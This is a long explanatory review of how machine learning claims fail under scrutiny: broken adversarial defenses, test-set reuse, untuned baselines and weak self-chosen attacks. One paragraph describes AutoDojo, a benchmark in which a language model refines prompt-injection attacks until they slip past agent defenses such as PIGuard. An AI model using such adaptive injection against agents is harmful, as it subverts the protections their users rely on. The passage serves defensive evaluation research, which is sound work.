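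Fort and Lakshminarayanan's model receives several copies of each image, at resolutions from 32 pixels across down to four, with random noise, shifts and color changes. Many layers of the network then each predict the class. For every class, the model takes roughly the third-highest score across the layers rather than the average, so that an attacker can't succeed by completely fooling one layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also believed in the defense because, when they attacked it without tightly limiting the changes to the image, the images began to look like the target class to a person, which also happens with models that really are robust.

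In November 2024 Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported that an attack designed for this defense reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. Their attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and in each round they mistakenly measured the 8/255 limit from the output of the previous round instead of from the original image, so the changes could reach 160/255. Fort found the error by tracking the size of the changes in his own version of the attack, as he describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The attackers promptly acknowledged it.

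They then worked with another team, including Croce and Hein, that had been attacking the same defense independently. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the corrected results for 100 test images. Each row below keeps the improvements from the rows above it, except the last, which combines both teams' results.

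| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy that averages the layers, then used on the real model | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over many random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Both teams' attacks combined | 10.9% | 13.6% |

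Even ordinary PGD did better than the whole suite, probably because its 500 steps handled the randomness better. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing the rule for combining layers while building the attack. That rule had been hiding the useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues needed no new technique. They also ran an existing check that plants an adversarial example near every test image and measures whether the original evaluation can find it. The evaluation passed only 60 percent of the time, so running this check before publication could have shown that the evaluation was too weak.

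The corrected result does not quite refute the original headline figure, because Zhang and colleagues trained the defense with the public code. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had used larger models and longer training for their best results and had not released those models. In his reply, Fort gives a preliminary accuracy just above 20 percent on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version, under an attack that stayed within the limit. This is far below the 42.66 percent of the best adversarially trained model. Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks are not errors by the model. He showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures with a short list of possible answers, and most people agreed with the model that a house was a road and a sea was a mountain. This is weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their altered images could be read this way.

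The error in the first attack mattered, but it was easy to find because anyone with the altered images can measure how far they are from the originals. Zhang and colleagues now save the final images and check them with a separate program, which would have caught the error.

### Diffusion purification

DiffPure (2022) adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. Removing the noise takes dozens of steps, and computing an exact gradient through all of them needs more memory than most computers have, so the DiffPure paper used an approximation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) instead imitated the process with fewer steps and computed the gradient through those directly.

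With that gradient, AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 63.60 percent. PGD, averaging over 20 random draws at each step, reduced it to 46.84 percent, so one well-chosen attack was almost 17 points stronger than a suite of four. Lee and Kim advise against using AutoAttack for defenses of this type. *DiffAttack* (2023) got almost the same result, 46.88 percent, with a different attack. *ADBM* (2024) nevertheless judged the existing tests of DiffPure insufficient.

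DiffPure and Ensemble Everything Everywhere are randomized defenses, so neither meets RobustBench's entry rules. Both papers still used AutoAttack, and Ensemble Everything Everywhere compared its scores directly with the leaderboard's. "Robust accuracy under AutoAttack" can therefore be fairly reliable in one paper and nearly meaningless in another, and a reader can't tell which from the label.

### What happens to ordinary test sets

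CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have been the standard tests of image classifiers for more than a decade, and researchers choose among designs partly by their scores. Over time this could produce models that do better on those particular test images but not on others. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected new test images for both datasets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

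The models stayed in nearly the same order on the new test sets, although their loss of accuracy at first looks like what happened to the defenses. The newest models lost the least. They should have lost the most if repeated tuning had produced the high scores, because their designers had had the most chances to tune. A model one point ahead on the old CIFAR-10 test was typically about 1.7 points ahead on the new one, and for ImageNet the figure was about 1.1. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because their new images were slightly harder, rather than because the field had overfitted its tests. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the new images had been matched to the old ones, which left about 3.6 points unexplained.

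Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison. Contestants can submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the hidden data. The organizers use another part only once, to decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

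RobustBench ran a similar check on defenses, testing its models under AutoAttack on other versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, including the one Recht and colleagues collected. Models that did better on the original images generally did better on the other versions too, so overfitting to particular images does not seem to be what inflates the scores of broken defenses.

Leaderboards can still mislead when entrants choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance shifted each score by about 10 points either way, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.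 Real versions differ, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine, but readers can't correct for the rest without knowing how many versions were tested. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

### The arithmetic of reuse

A test score is an average over images that someone drew at random, and statisticians can say how far such an average is likely to be from the truth. Let *A* be a model's real accuracy over all images of the relevant kind, and *Â* its accuracy on *n* random test images. Hoeffding's inequality gives

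$$P\big(|\hat A-A|>t\big)\ \le\ 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

For *k* models, the chance that at least one score is off by more than *t* is at most *k* times as large. Statisticians call this step a union bound. Setting the total to 5 percent and solving for *t* gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 models and 10,000 images, this margin is √(10.6/20,000), or about 0.023. With 95 percent probability, every one of the 1,000 scores, including the winner's, is within 2.3 points of its true value. The margin would be 1.4 points for a single model and 3.0 points for a million, because it depends on the number of models only through a logarithm. This sort of bound also holds under private testing of the kind found on Chatbot Arena, as long as *k* includes the hidden versions.

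The calculation assumes that the models were fixed before anyone saw a score. A contestant who uses earlier scores to build later entries can do much better than the bound suggests. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how. On a test with two possible answers, a contestant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. About half will score slightly above 50 percent, and the contestant reverses every answer in the rest, which puts them above 50 percent too. A majority vote over the 1,000 sets will then score about 60 percent on 10,000 test images, but it would get 50 percent on new ones. The Kaggle results suggest that people rarely do anything like this.

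For an attack suite, the same inequality bounds the error in a model's accuracy *under that suite*. With 10,000 images, that number is as trustworthy as any other test score. But a defense claim concerns robust accuracy, and no inequality of this type limits the gap between robust accuracy and the suite score, so robust accuracy may equal the suite score or be zero.

Using a million test images instead of 10,000 would shrink the margin of error for 1,000 models from 2.3 points to about 0.2, but it would not close the 51-point gap between AutoAttack and the best attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere. That attack used only 100 images, which gives a single score a margin of nearly 14 points, still far too small to explain the gap.

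The inequality applies to test images because they are a random sample of the population the score is meant to describe. The four attacks in AutoAttack are not a random sample, and a defense's designers know them in advance. If the designers keep changing a model until AutoAttack fails, the model may be robust or may only stop those four attacks, and its score will be the same in either case.

### What a suite is good for

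AutoAttack is still useful for rejecting defenses. If it reduces a model's accuracy to zero, the claim of robustness is false, and nobody needs to design a special attack to show that.

A fixed suite also works well for comparing models of the same kind. The top of the leaderboard consists mostly of ordinary adversarially trained networks that differ in size, training data and details of the method. For about a dozen of them, RobustBench also lists a slightly stronger attack, usually by the model's own developers, which lowers the suite score by at most 0.13 points and often by 0.01 or 0.02. These attacks resemble the ones in the suite, so this is not a severe test. Still, the reductions are tiny compared with the 30 points between Mądry's model and the current leader, and progress of that size among similar models is very unlikely to be an illusion. The comparison becomes unreliable when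 one model has a component that the others lack, as the MeanSparse and SODEF entries show.

Attacks can also overfit to a few familiar targets. Croce and colleagues note that researchers had long tested new attacks on the same two well-known defenses, and that the best attacks on Mądry's model differed by only 0.03 or 0.04 points. A collection of many robust models lets researchers test attacks on more varied targets.

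A benchmark can adapt its attacks to each defense instead of using a fixed set. *AutoDojo*, which tests defenses against prompt injection in AI agents, gives a language model a list of earlier injection attempts and how often each succeeded. The model suggests possible reasons some failed, writes a new attempt, and repeats this for a few rounds. The procedure uses only whether each attack worked, so anyone can run it on any defense. On one agent, PIGuard, a filter trained to detect injections, blocked every fixed attack but let through 28 percent of the adapted ones. Progent, a defense that restricts the actions an agent may take, held up against the adapted attacks.

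Fixed tests cause the same problem for agents that look at pages as images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports that when each page was compressed, accuracy was 40.0 percent against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3 percent against one who did.

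## Untuned baselines: claims that vanished in controlled re-runs

Most machine learning papers claim that a new method scores higher than an older one, called the baseline, and make no claim about attackers. Both scores depend on hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how far the model's weights move at each step). They also depend on the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights. Since 2017, several teams have repeated such comparisons after searching for good settings for the old methods as well as the new ones. Much of the published lead usually disappeared.

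### Language models and image generators

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three kinds of network that predict the next word or character in a text. The LSTM dates from 1997 and often serves as a baseline. The recurrent highway network was new and had done very well on several datasets. A program had designed the third, the NAS cell, by searching through thousands of candidates. Melis and colleagues gave all three the same number of weights and let an automatic tuner choose up to seven settings. Tuning one version of the LSTM took about 1,500 trials.

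The table gives results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, for networks with 24 to 28 million weights. Perplexity measures how uncertain a network is about the next word, so lower is better.

| Network | Earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All three networks improved, but the LSTM improved most and went from last to first. Melis and colleagues think the highway network gained little because its developers had already tuned it well, which they call "nearly unavoidable during model development". They concede that their setup might favor the LSTM. They retrained the best models with new seeds and concluded that a gap of 1.0 was reliable, so the LSTM's lead of 1.4 over the NAS cell is probably real but small. On a second dataset the LSTM led by more,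 and on a third the networks were nearly equal. Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, independently got a plain LSTM to 57.3 on the Penn Treebank.

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, did the same for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They tested seven kinds of GAN and one older type of image generator on four image datasets. They tried 100 random combinations of settings for each method, then trained the best one 50 more times with different seeds. They found that most of the GANs could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that a "bad" method with a large search budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget.

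They add in the abstract that no method consistently outperformed the original GAN in its usual form. Their results are slightly more favorable to the newer methods. One of these, the Wasserstein GAN, had a better average than the original on all four datasets, although the difference on one was far too small to matter. A variant of it scored 30.0 against the original's 55.0 on photographs of faces (lower is better), but 20.3 against 6.8 on handwritten digits. Which method looks like an improvement can therefore depend on the dataset.

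### Recommender systems and metric learning

Some baselines are weak because researchers chose the wrong methods to compare against. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 leading-conference papers that proposed neural networks for recommending items such as films or articles. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. They compared these seven with simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, and gave each simple method 35 tuning trials. The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural networks. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method from 2011.

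On one dataset of product ratings, recommending the same popular items to everyone worked best. It put the right item among the top five for 54 percent of users, compared with 42 percent for the neural network, whose developers had not included that baseline. Another network was 50 percent better than any simple method on the training and test split its developers had released. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made their own random splits, it did no better than recommending popular items. They asked the developers about the unusual split and got no explanation.

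Several later papers had used one of the six beaten networks as a baseline, as if it were the state of the art, so outperforming it proved little.

The comparison was not perfectly even, because the neural networks kept the settings from their original papers while the simple methods got new ones. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues argue that this is fair, since the data and test procedure were the same and the original developers had already looked for the best settings. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), gave each baseline 50 tuning trials. Of the 26 papers it covered, 12 were reproducible, and older methods outperformed 11 of those 12.

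Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found the same thing in metric learning, which trains a model to place similar images close together for image search. They tested 13 training objectives from 2006 to 2019, plus a version of one that selects its training examples differently. They gave each 50 rounds of automatic tuning and ten final runs on each of three photo collections. Many papers had reported more than doubling the accuracy of the 2006 method. In the re-run, that method had the highest accuracy on photographs of birds, 68.1 percent. The best newer method beat it by 3.7 percentage points on cars and 3.1 on products.

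Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low baseline figures to a 2016 paper. Its code used only a small fraction of the image pairs in each training step and set one important setting to 1, when the best value is about 0.1. Most later papers copied these numbers instead of running the old methods themselves. Other papers changed more than the method they were testing. One widely cited paper used a stronger pretrained network than its rivals did, and that network was already 7.6 points more accurate on the bird dataset before any metric learning.

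### How extra trials create a lead

This can happen without dishonesty. Developers spend months trying many settings and fixing problems in their own method. For the baseline, they use default settings, a short search, or a number copied from an earlier paper. They report the best result for each method.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A researcher compares an "old" method with a "new" one that is the same program under another name. When trained with a random setting and a random seed, the program averages 70 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Half of the variance comes from the setting and half from the seed. The researcher tries five settings for the old method and 100 for the new one, running each setting once.

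If scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above.

| What the researcher does | Old method | New method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the best run of each | 72.3% | 75.0% | 2.7 points |
| Runs the two winning settings again with new seeds | 71.2% | 72.5% | 1.3 points |
| Also gives the old method 100 trials, then uses new seeds | 72.5% | 72.5% | none |

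If a new method gets 100 runs and its baseline gets 5, and all the scores come from the same distribution, the new method will appear to win about 95 percent of the time, because each of the 105 runs is equally likely to be the best. This holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the runs are independent and don't tie.

Re-running with new seeds removes the part of the lead that came from luck. The rest comes from a better setting, which the old method would also have found with more trials. A second team that carefully re-ran the published settings would therefore still find a 1.3-point lead between two identical programs, and only tuning both equally would remove it.

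### Random seeds and small samples

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error in a game or a simulated world, one algorithm can appear to beat another by chance alone. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated animal run, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages as if they came from two algorithms. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). The paper shows only one of the 126 possible splits, so the experiment proves that such gaps can happen but not how often.

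The choice of code mattered too. Three public implementations of that algorithm, run with the same settings on the same task, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points. A new method's lead therefore depends on which implementation an author downloads as the baseline.

Few researchers ran enough trials to notice this. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as had their own. Some authors reported only their best few runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) notes that several well-known code collections included a tool that searches for the best seed.

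Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured the problem on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, where most earlier papers had used three or five runs per game. They ran five published algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small random subsets of the runs to see how much the usual summary, the median score across games, would vary. They estimated that a reliable median needs about 50 to 100 runs, more than most research groups can do. Even with 100 runs on each side, the medians from two sets of runs of the same algorithm could differ by 20 percent.

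Agarwal and colleagues also found a ranking that depended on the scoring method. Published results put an algorithm called CURL ahead of a rival, DER, but CURL's results were its highest scores during training, while others reported scores at the end. When they scored DER the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL's published result.

Small samples can also make a good method look bad, and its developers may then abandon it. Noise favors new methods in published results mainly because people publish the ones that seem to win. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range of plausible scores instead of a single number, and averaging the middle half of all runs, which gives a more stable estimate than the median.

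### Optimizers in 2025 and 2026

The same problem has come up with optimizers, the rules that decide how to change a model's weights during training. The standard one for language models is AdamW, and many papers claim that a newer optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten rivals by adjusting one setting at a time until no change helped. They started from a training recipe many of those papers had used for AdamW. Changing only its learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, as large a gain as most of the new optimizers claimed.

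No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion weights the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times. Optimizers such as Muon, which treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting every weight separately, did have a real advantage on models under 520 million weights, where they were about 1.3 times as fast.

*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine things to tune for a fair AdamW baseline. It also warns against the opposite error of forcing AdamW's settings on a new optimizer that needs different ones. Few people publish corrections of unfair comparisons. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) describes a researcher who found that a paper introducing a new optimizer had used a badly tuned baseline. He documented this only on Twitter because he thought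 other researchers would not value a publication about it.

Comparing methods with equal tuning can also show that the old method is worse. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) compared seven optimizers on diffusion models, which can generate text and molecules as well as images. Researchers had been copying AdamW's settings from paper to paper without testing alternatives for text. Each optimizer had 50 or 100 trials per task, and the best settings were then used for three full training runs. AdamW lost clearly on two of the four tasks. The gap was only 0.1 to 0.3 percent on one, but on the other, a model of news text, Muon reached a perplexity of 61.6 against AdamW's 68.2.

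Equal comparisons are still rare in the fast-growing field of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems try to get better at improving themselves. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, found 26 studies claiming that a system's method of improvement had become better. Only four compared the earlier and later methods from the same starting point with the same budget. Of 90 studies that described their own systems as self-improving, 22 percent checked the results of at least two full re-runs. Claims made without these checks may still be true, but the worked example above shows how such a claim could be false without anyone noticing.

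### Weak baselines and weak attacks

In a defense paper, the attack takes the place of the baseline. It is the opponent that the new method has to beat, and the authors decide how hard to work on it. Let $A_i$ be a new method's score in the *i*th of *k* trials, and $B_j$ the baseline's score in the *j*th of *m* trials. For a defense, let $R_j$ be the model's accuracy under the *j*th of *m* attacks. The headline results are

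$$\text{lead}=\max_{i\le k}A_i-\max_{j\le m}B_j,\qquad \text{reported robust accuracy}=\min_{j\le m}R_j.$$

An extra tuning trial for a baseline or an extra attack on a defense can lower the reported improvement or robustness but never raise it, so authors who put less effort into the baseline or attack get better headline results.

Sometimes the neglected setting is the same. AdamW's learning rate and the step size that Tramèr and colleagues tripled in one attack both control how far each step moves. Schaeffer and colleagues cite broken security claims and the reinforcement learning re-runs together, as cases where the original numbers may be reproducible but the conclusions drawn from them are wrong.

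A baseline comparison involves two existing methods, but a defense's claim of robustness covers all attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet. If a paper reports that a highway network beats an LSTM on the Penn Treebank, a second team can tune both until the scores stop improving, as Melis and colleagues did, and measure the gap that remains. More tuning might shift the result slightly. A defense's accuracy, however, can stop falling as attackers adjust one attack and then collapse under a different one.

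A claim to be the state of the art falls somewhere between these cases. It covers every earlier method, so a single neglected method that performs better can refute it, as the popularity ranking did for one of the recommender networks. But the list of earlier methods is finite, and a diligent author can check the plausible ones.

The failures also have different consequences. When a new method loses its lead, it usually still works as well as its developers reported, or better. The highway network lost first place in the re-run, but its perplexity improved from 65.4 to 62.2, so its existing users had missed only the chance to use something simpler. When a defense breaks, its own score falls, and its users turn out to have less protection than they thought.

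### What a re-run leaves open

A controlled re-run can show that a published improvement disappears under the conditions tested, but not that the new idea never helps. FastAP was among the worst objectives in Musgrave and colleagues' main experiment on bird images, but it did as well as the others when they trained with batches of 256 images instead of 32. Lucic and colleagues used one network design and fairly simple images, and said they could not rule out that some methods would win clearly under other conditions.

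Rankings also depend on the choice of measure. In the comparison by Bolatov and colleagues, an optimizer called Schedule-Free came last of seven on molecules by perplexity but first by how closely the generated molecules resembled real ones.

Anyone who re-runs a comparison also has to make choices on a limited budget. Wen and colleagues ranked Muon well above the optimizer MARS, while another careful benchmark from 2025 put MARS ahead. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how much text each team processed per training step. Developers of a method that loses can nearly always reply that it needed different settings, and sometimes they are right. Re-runs also cover only methods that still run. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could not test the methods in 11 of their first 18 papers, and those might have done better or worse than the seven they tested.

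Ideas can also improve after a disappointing re-run. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) starts from the AdamW baseline of Wen and colleagues and reports that ordinary Muon is again about 10 percent faster at 1.2 billion weights. A variant that keeps the size of the weight matrices fixed is 20 to 30 percent faster, and its advantage grows with longer training. The variant also beat AdamW at 8 billion weights, but the researchers chose both optimizers' settings by hand in that test, so the result is open to the objection that the first paper raised against others.

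## How defense authors choose their own attacks

Defense authors usually run the attacks that test their own defense, and every attack leaves them many choices. Psychologists have measured how far such choices can distort a study's result. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called them "researcher degrees of freedom".

### Four choices in psychology

Psychologists usually call a finding statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. A researcher who fixes the analysis in advance and studies an effect that does not exist should therefore get a false positive about 5 percent of the time. Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect, starting with 20 people in each group, and let an imaginary researcher make as many as four common choices after seeing the data. They ran 15,000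 simulations for every row of the table except the first.

| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the planned analysis | 5% |
| Measure two outcomes and report either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender in one of two ways, or not at all | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
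| All four | 60.7% |

No single choice does much harm, but a researcher who uses all four is more likely than not to find an effect that isn't there. To demonstrate this with real people, Simmons and colleagues had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, and then asked for their birth dates. In a legitimate analysis with a few flexible choices, the students who had heard the Beatles came out nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040).

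Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that choosing an analysis after seeing the data can invalidate a significance test, even if the researcher runs only one. In their invented example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a math test worded around health care, and Republicans to do better on one worded around the military. A difference among men only would fit the theory, since men may be more ideological. So would a difference among women only, since women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher looks at the data, sees a pattern among men, and runs one reasonable statistical test. The test no longer guarantees a 5 percent false positive rate, because different data would have led to a different test.

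Defense authors can just as innocently overestimate their defenses. If their first attack succeeds, they improve the defense, but if it fails, they have the result they hoped for and no obvious reason to improve the attack.

### What a defense author decides

The author chooses the loss function that the attack will increase, and the size and number of the attack's steps. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they also cite a case that needed a million. The author also decides how many times to restart the attack from a new random point. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten restarts, and Tramèr and colleagues note that repeating an attack can often reduce accuracy by 10 percent or more.

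If a defense is randomized, its author must decide how many random draws the attack should average over at each step. One of the 2018 conference defenses switches off random parts of the network, and its developers tested it with a one-step attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step and reduced accuracy to zero. The developers of random resizing and padding dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging over a sample of those choices was enough to break the defense.

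The permitted size of the changes matters too, because a reader who sees accuracy at only one size may miss warning signs at others. The paper on error-correcting codes reported a range of sizes. Accuracy was still nearly 40 percent when each pixel could change by up to half the color range, where no model should do better than guessing. The paper presented these results as evidence that the defense worked, but they showed that the attack was failing.

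Authors also choose which test images to count. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 images right and an attack fools it on 40 of those. Its accuracy under attack is 40 percent of all the images but 50 percent of the ones it originally got right. The published 33 percent for random resizing and padding counted only images the model originally got right.

Defense authors can weaken their attacks unintentionally by using a software library's default code. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the standard PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image of the search, so it reported a failure if an earlier image had fooled the model but the last one did not.

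### A poor loss and a borrowed attack

Two of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 show how a single choice in the attack can hide a weakness. The first defense replaces the loss used in training. Its network turns each image into a list of numbers and picks the class whose fixed target is nearest to that list. The developers attacked it with the usual loss, which works on class scores. In this model the highest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200, and gaps that large make the usual loss hard to increase.

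Tramèr and colleagues first divided the scores by a constant. This doesn't change the model's decisions, yet it cut accuracy under attack from 24 to 18 percent, which made them suspicious. They then ignored the scores and pulled each image's list of numbers toward the target of each wrong class in turn, which cut accuracy to below 0.5 percent.

The second is ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. The reconstruction has no usable gradient, so ME-Net's developers sensibly borrowed a technique from the 2018 attacks, which computes the gradient as if such a step left the image unchanged. But ME-Net deletes different pixels every time it processes an image, so each gradient was right for only one random deletion. The developers tried to deal with the randomness by restarting the attack, which does not make any gradient more reliable. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the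 gradient over 40 random deletions at every step, which accounts for the fall from 35 to 15 percent. The developers' own two adaptive attacks both did worse than the borrowed one, which suggests that neither suited the defense.

An attack that averages over a defense's random noise can still fail if it optimizes the wrong loss. Another of the thirteen defenses is a detector that adds noise to an image and flags it if the class scores shift too much. Its developers averaged over the noise in their attack, but they also made the model as certain as possible of the wrong answer, and the detector caught this unusual certainty. The paper claimed to detect 71 percent of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the noise, but they gave each altered image the same scores as an ordinary picture from another class, and the detector caught none of them.

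### When to stop looking

Every defense author eventually stops designing attacks. If a defense is worthless and each serious attempt to design an attack has an independent 20 percent chance of breaking it, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is 0.8ᵏ. By comparison, if a psychologist runs *k* independent tests of an effect that does not exist, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

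| Number of tries | Psychologist finds an effect that isn't there | Defense author misses a weakness that is there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 5 | 23% | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | 11% |
| 20 | 64% | 1% |

Searching for significance, often called p-hacking, goes wrong because the researcher keeps looking until something appears. Defense evaluations have the opposite problem, because the author stops looking for a successful attack too soon. An author who tries five attacks on each defense may honestly report a thorough evaluation and still miss a third of the worthless defenses.

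Twenty tries by one person are probably weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the same person tends to overlook the same things. Suppose the author has a 40 percent chance of finding the weakness on each try in half of the worthless defenses, and never looks in the right place in the other half. The average chance on the first try is still 20 percent, but 54 percent of the worthless defenses survive five tries and 50 percent survive twenty. A second attacker with different habits would then help more than any number of further tries by the author.

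Authors also have little to gain from attacking their own defenses further. Carlini wrote in his 2020 post that someone who has spent six months on a defense has no reason to seriously try to break it, because a successful attack would make the work unpublishable. He does not think anyone plans a bad evaluation. Good attacks take time, and reviewers rarely demand them.

A long search for a significant result can do harm in psychology because any one result may be a fluke, and more tests produce more flukes. By contrast, an altered image that stays within the limit and fools the model does so no matter how many earlier attempts failed. Randomized defenses are the exception. One of the thirteen misclassified even unaltered images of digits 5 to 10 percent of the time, so an attacker who kept submitting the same picture would eventually succeed by luck. Counting that as a break would be much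 like p-hacking, which is why Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on one randomized defense as successful only if the model gave ten wrong answers out of ten.

### Preregistration and the test set

Psychologists' best-known remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect the data. Gelman and Loken distinguish a test chosen in advance from one chosen in response to the data, and preregistration is a way to guarantee that the test was chosen in advance. Simmons and colleagues similarly demand that authors decide, before they start collecting data, when they will stop.

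A defense author who preregistered the attacks would commit to a static test. The plan would come before the author knew how the defense resists attack, and it would rule out the revisions that make an attack adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues describe a series of revisions that nobody could have planned beforehand, against a defense that combines three networks and four scoring terms. They tried more steps and more random samples, which did not help. Random changes with thousands of restarts did surprisingly well, and while looking into why, they noticed how unstable the model's answers were. They next found that only one of the four terms mattered and attacked that one alone. This fooled the classifier but not always the detector attached to it, and their first attempt to fool the detector directly failed. Finally they made the image's internal representation match that of an image from another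 class, which worked every time on CIFAR-10.

Authors can still fix some things in advance, such as the threat model, the size limit, the test images and how to count them. These define the claim, and changing them after a bad result would be ordinary p-hacking. For the attacks themselves, sensitivity analysis is a closer parallel than preregistration. It checks whether a conclusion holds under other reasonable analyses, and Rubin (2017) discusses it as one alternative to preregistration in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*.

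Developers attack their defense many times while they build it, and change it in response. Athalye and colleagues compare these attacks to the data used to tune a model. They suggest that someone should design a new attack once the defense is final, and compare this step to evaluating a model on the test data. If the developers then change the defense again, that attack no longer counts as adaptive.

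Comparing this with reusing a test set explains why an attack used to develop a defense is weak evidence for it, since the developers have already adjusted the defense until that attack fails. The comparison is less helpful for deciding what to do next, because reusing a test set slowly makes its scores less reliable, whereas further attacks on a finished defense can only bring the measured accuracy closer to the truth. Unlike a random test set, the final attack also depends on its designer's skill.

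### Checklists and warning signs

Readers of a defense paper can see which attacks failed but usually cannot tell whether those attacks were strong. Several groups have tried to give readers a way to check.

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues has a checklist of many simple tests. Doubling the number of steps should not make the attack more successful. Allowing larger changes to the picture should, and with no limit on the change the attack should always succeed, because it can replace the picture with one of something else. Random noise should not find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. An author who invents an attack should try it on a model that is known to be weak.

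Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that some useless defenses would pass every item, and note that some of the strongest known defenses do not. The first item under severe flaws is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. Pintor and colleagues say researchers mostly neglected such guidelines because they are hard to apply.

Pintor and colleagues therefore tried to automate part of the work. Their program watches an attack as it runs and raises six possible warnings:

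- The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it.
- The loss jumps when tiny random noise changes the image.
- The search found an adversarial example and then discarded it.
- The loss was still improving when the search stopped.
- The altered images fool a simplified copy of the defense but not the defense itself.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the changes.

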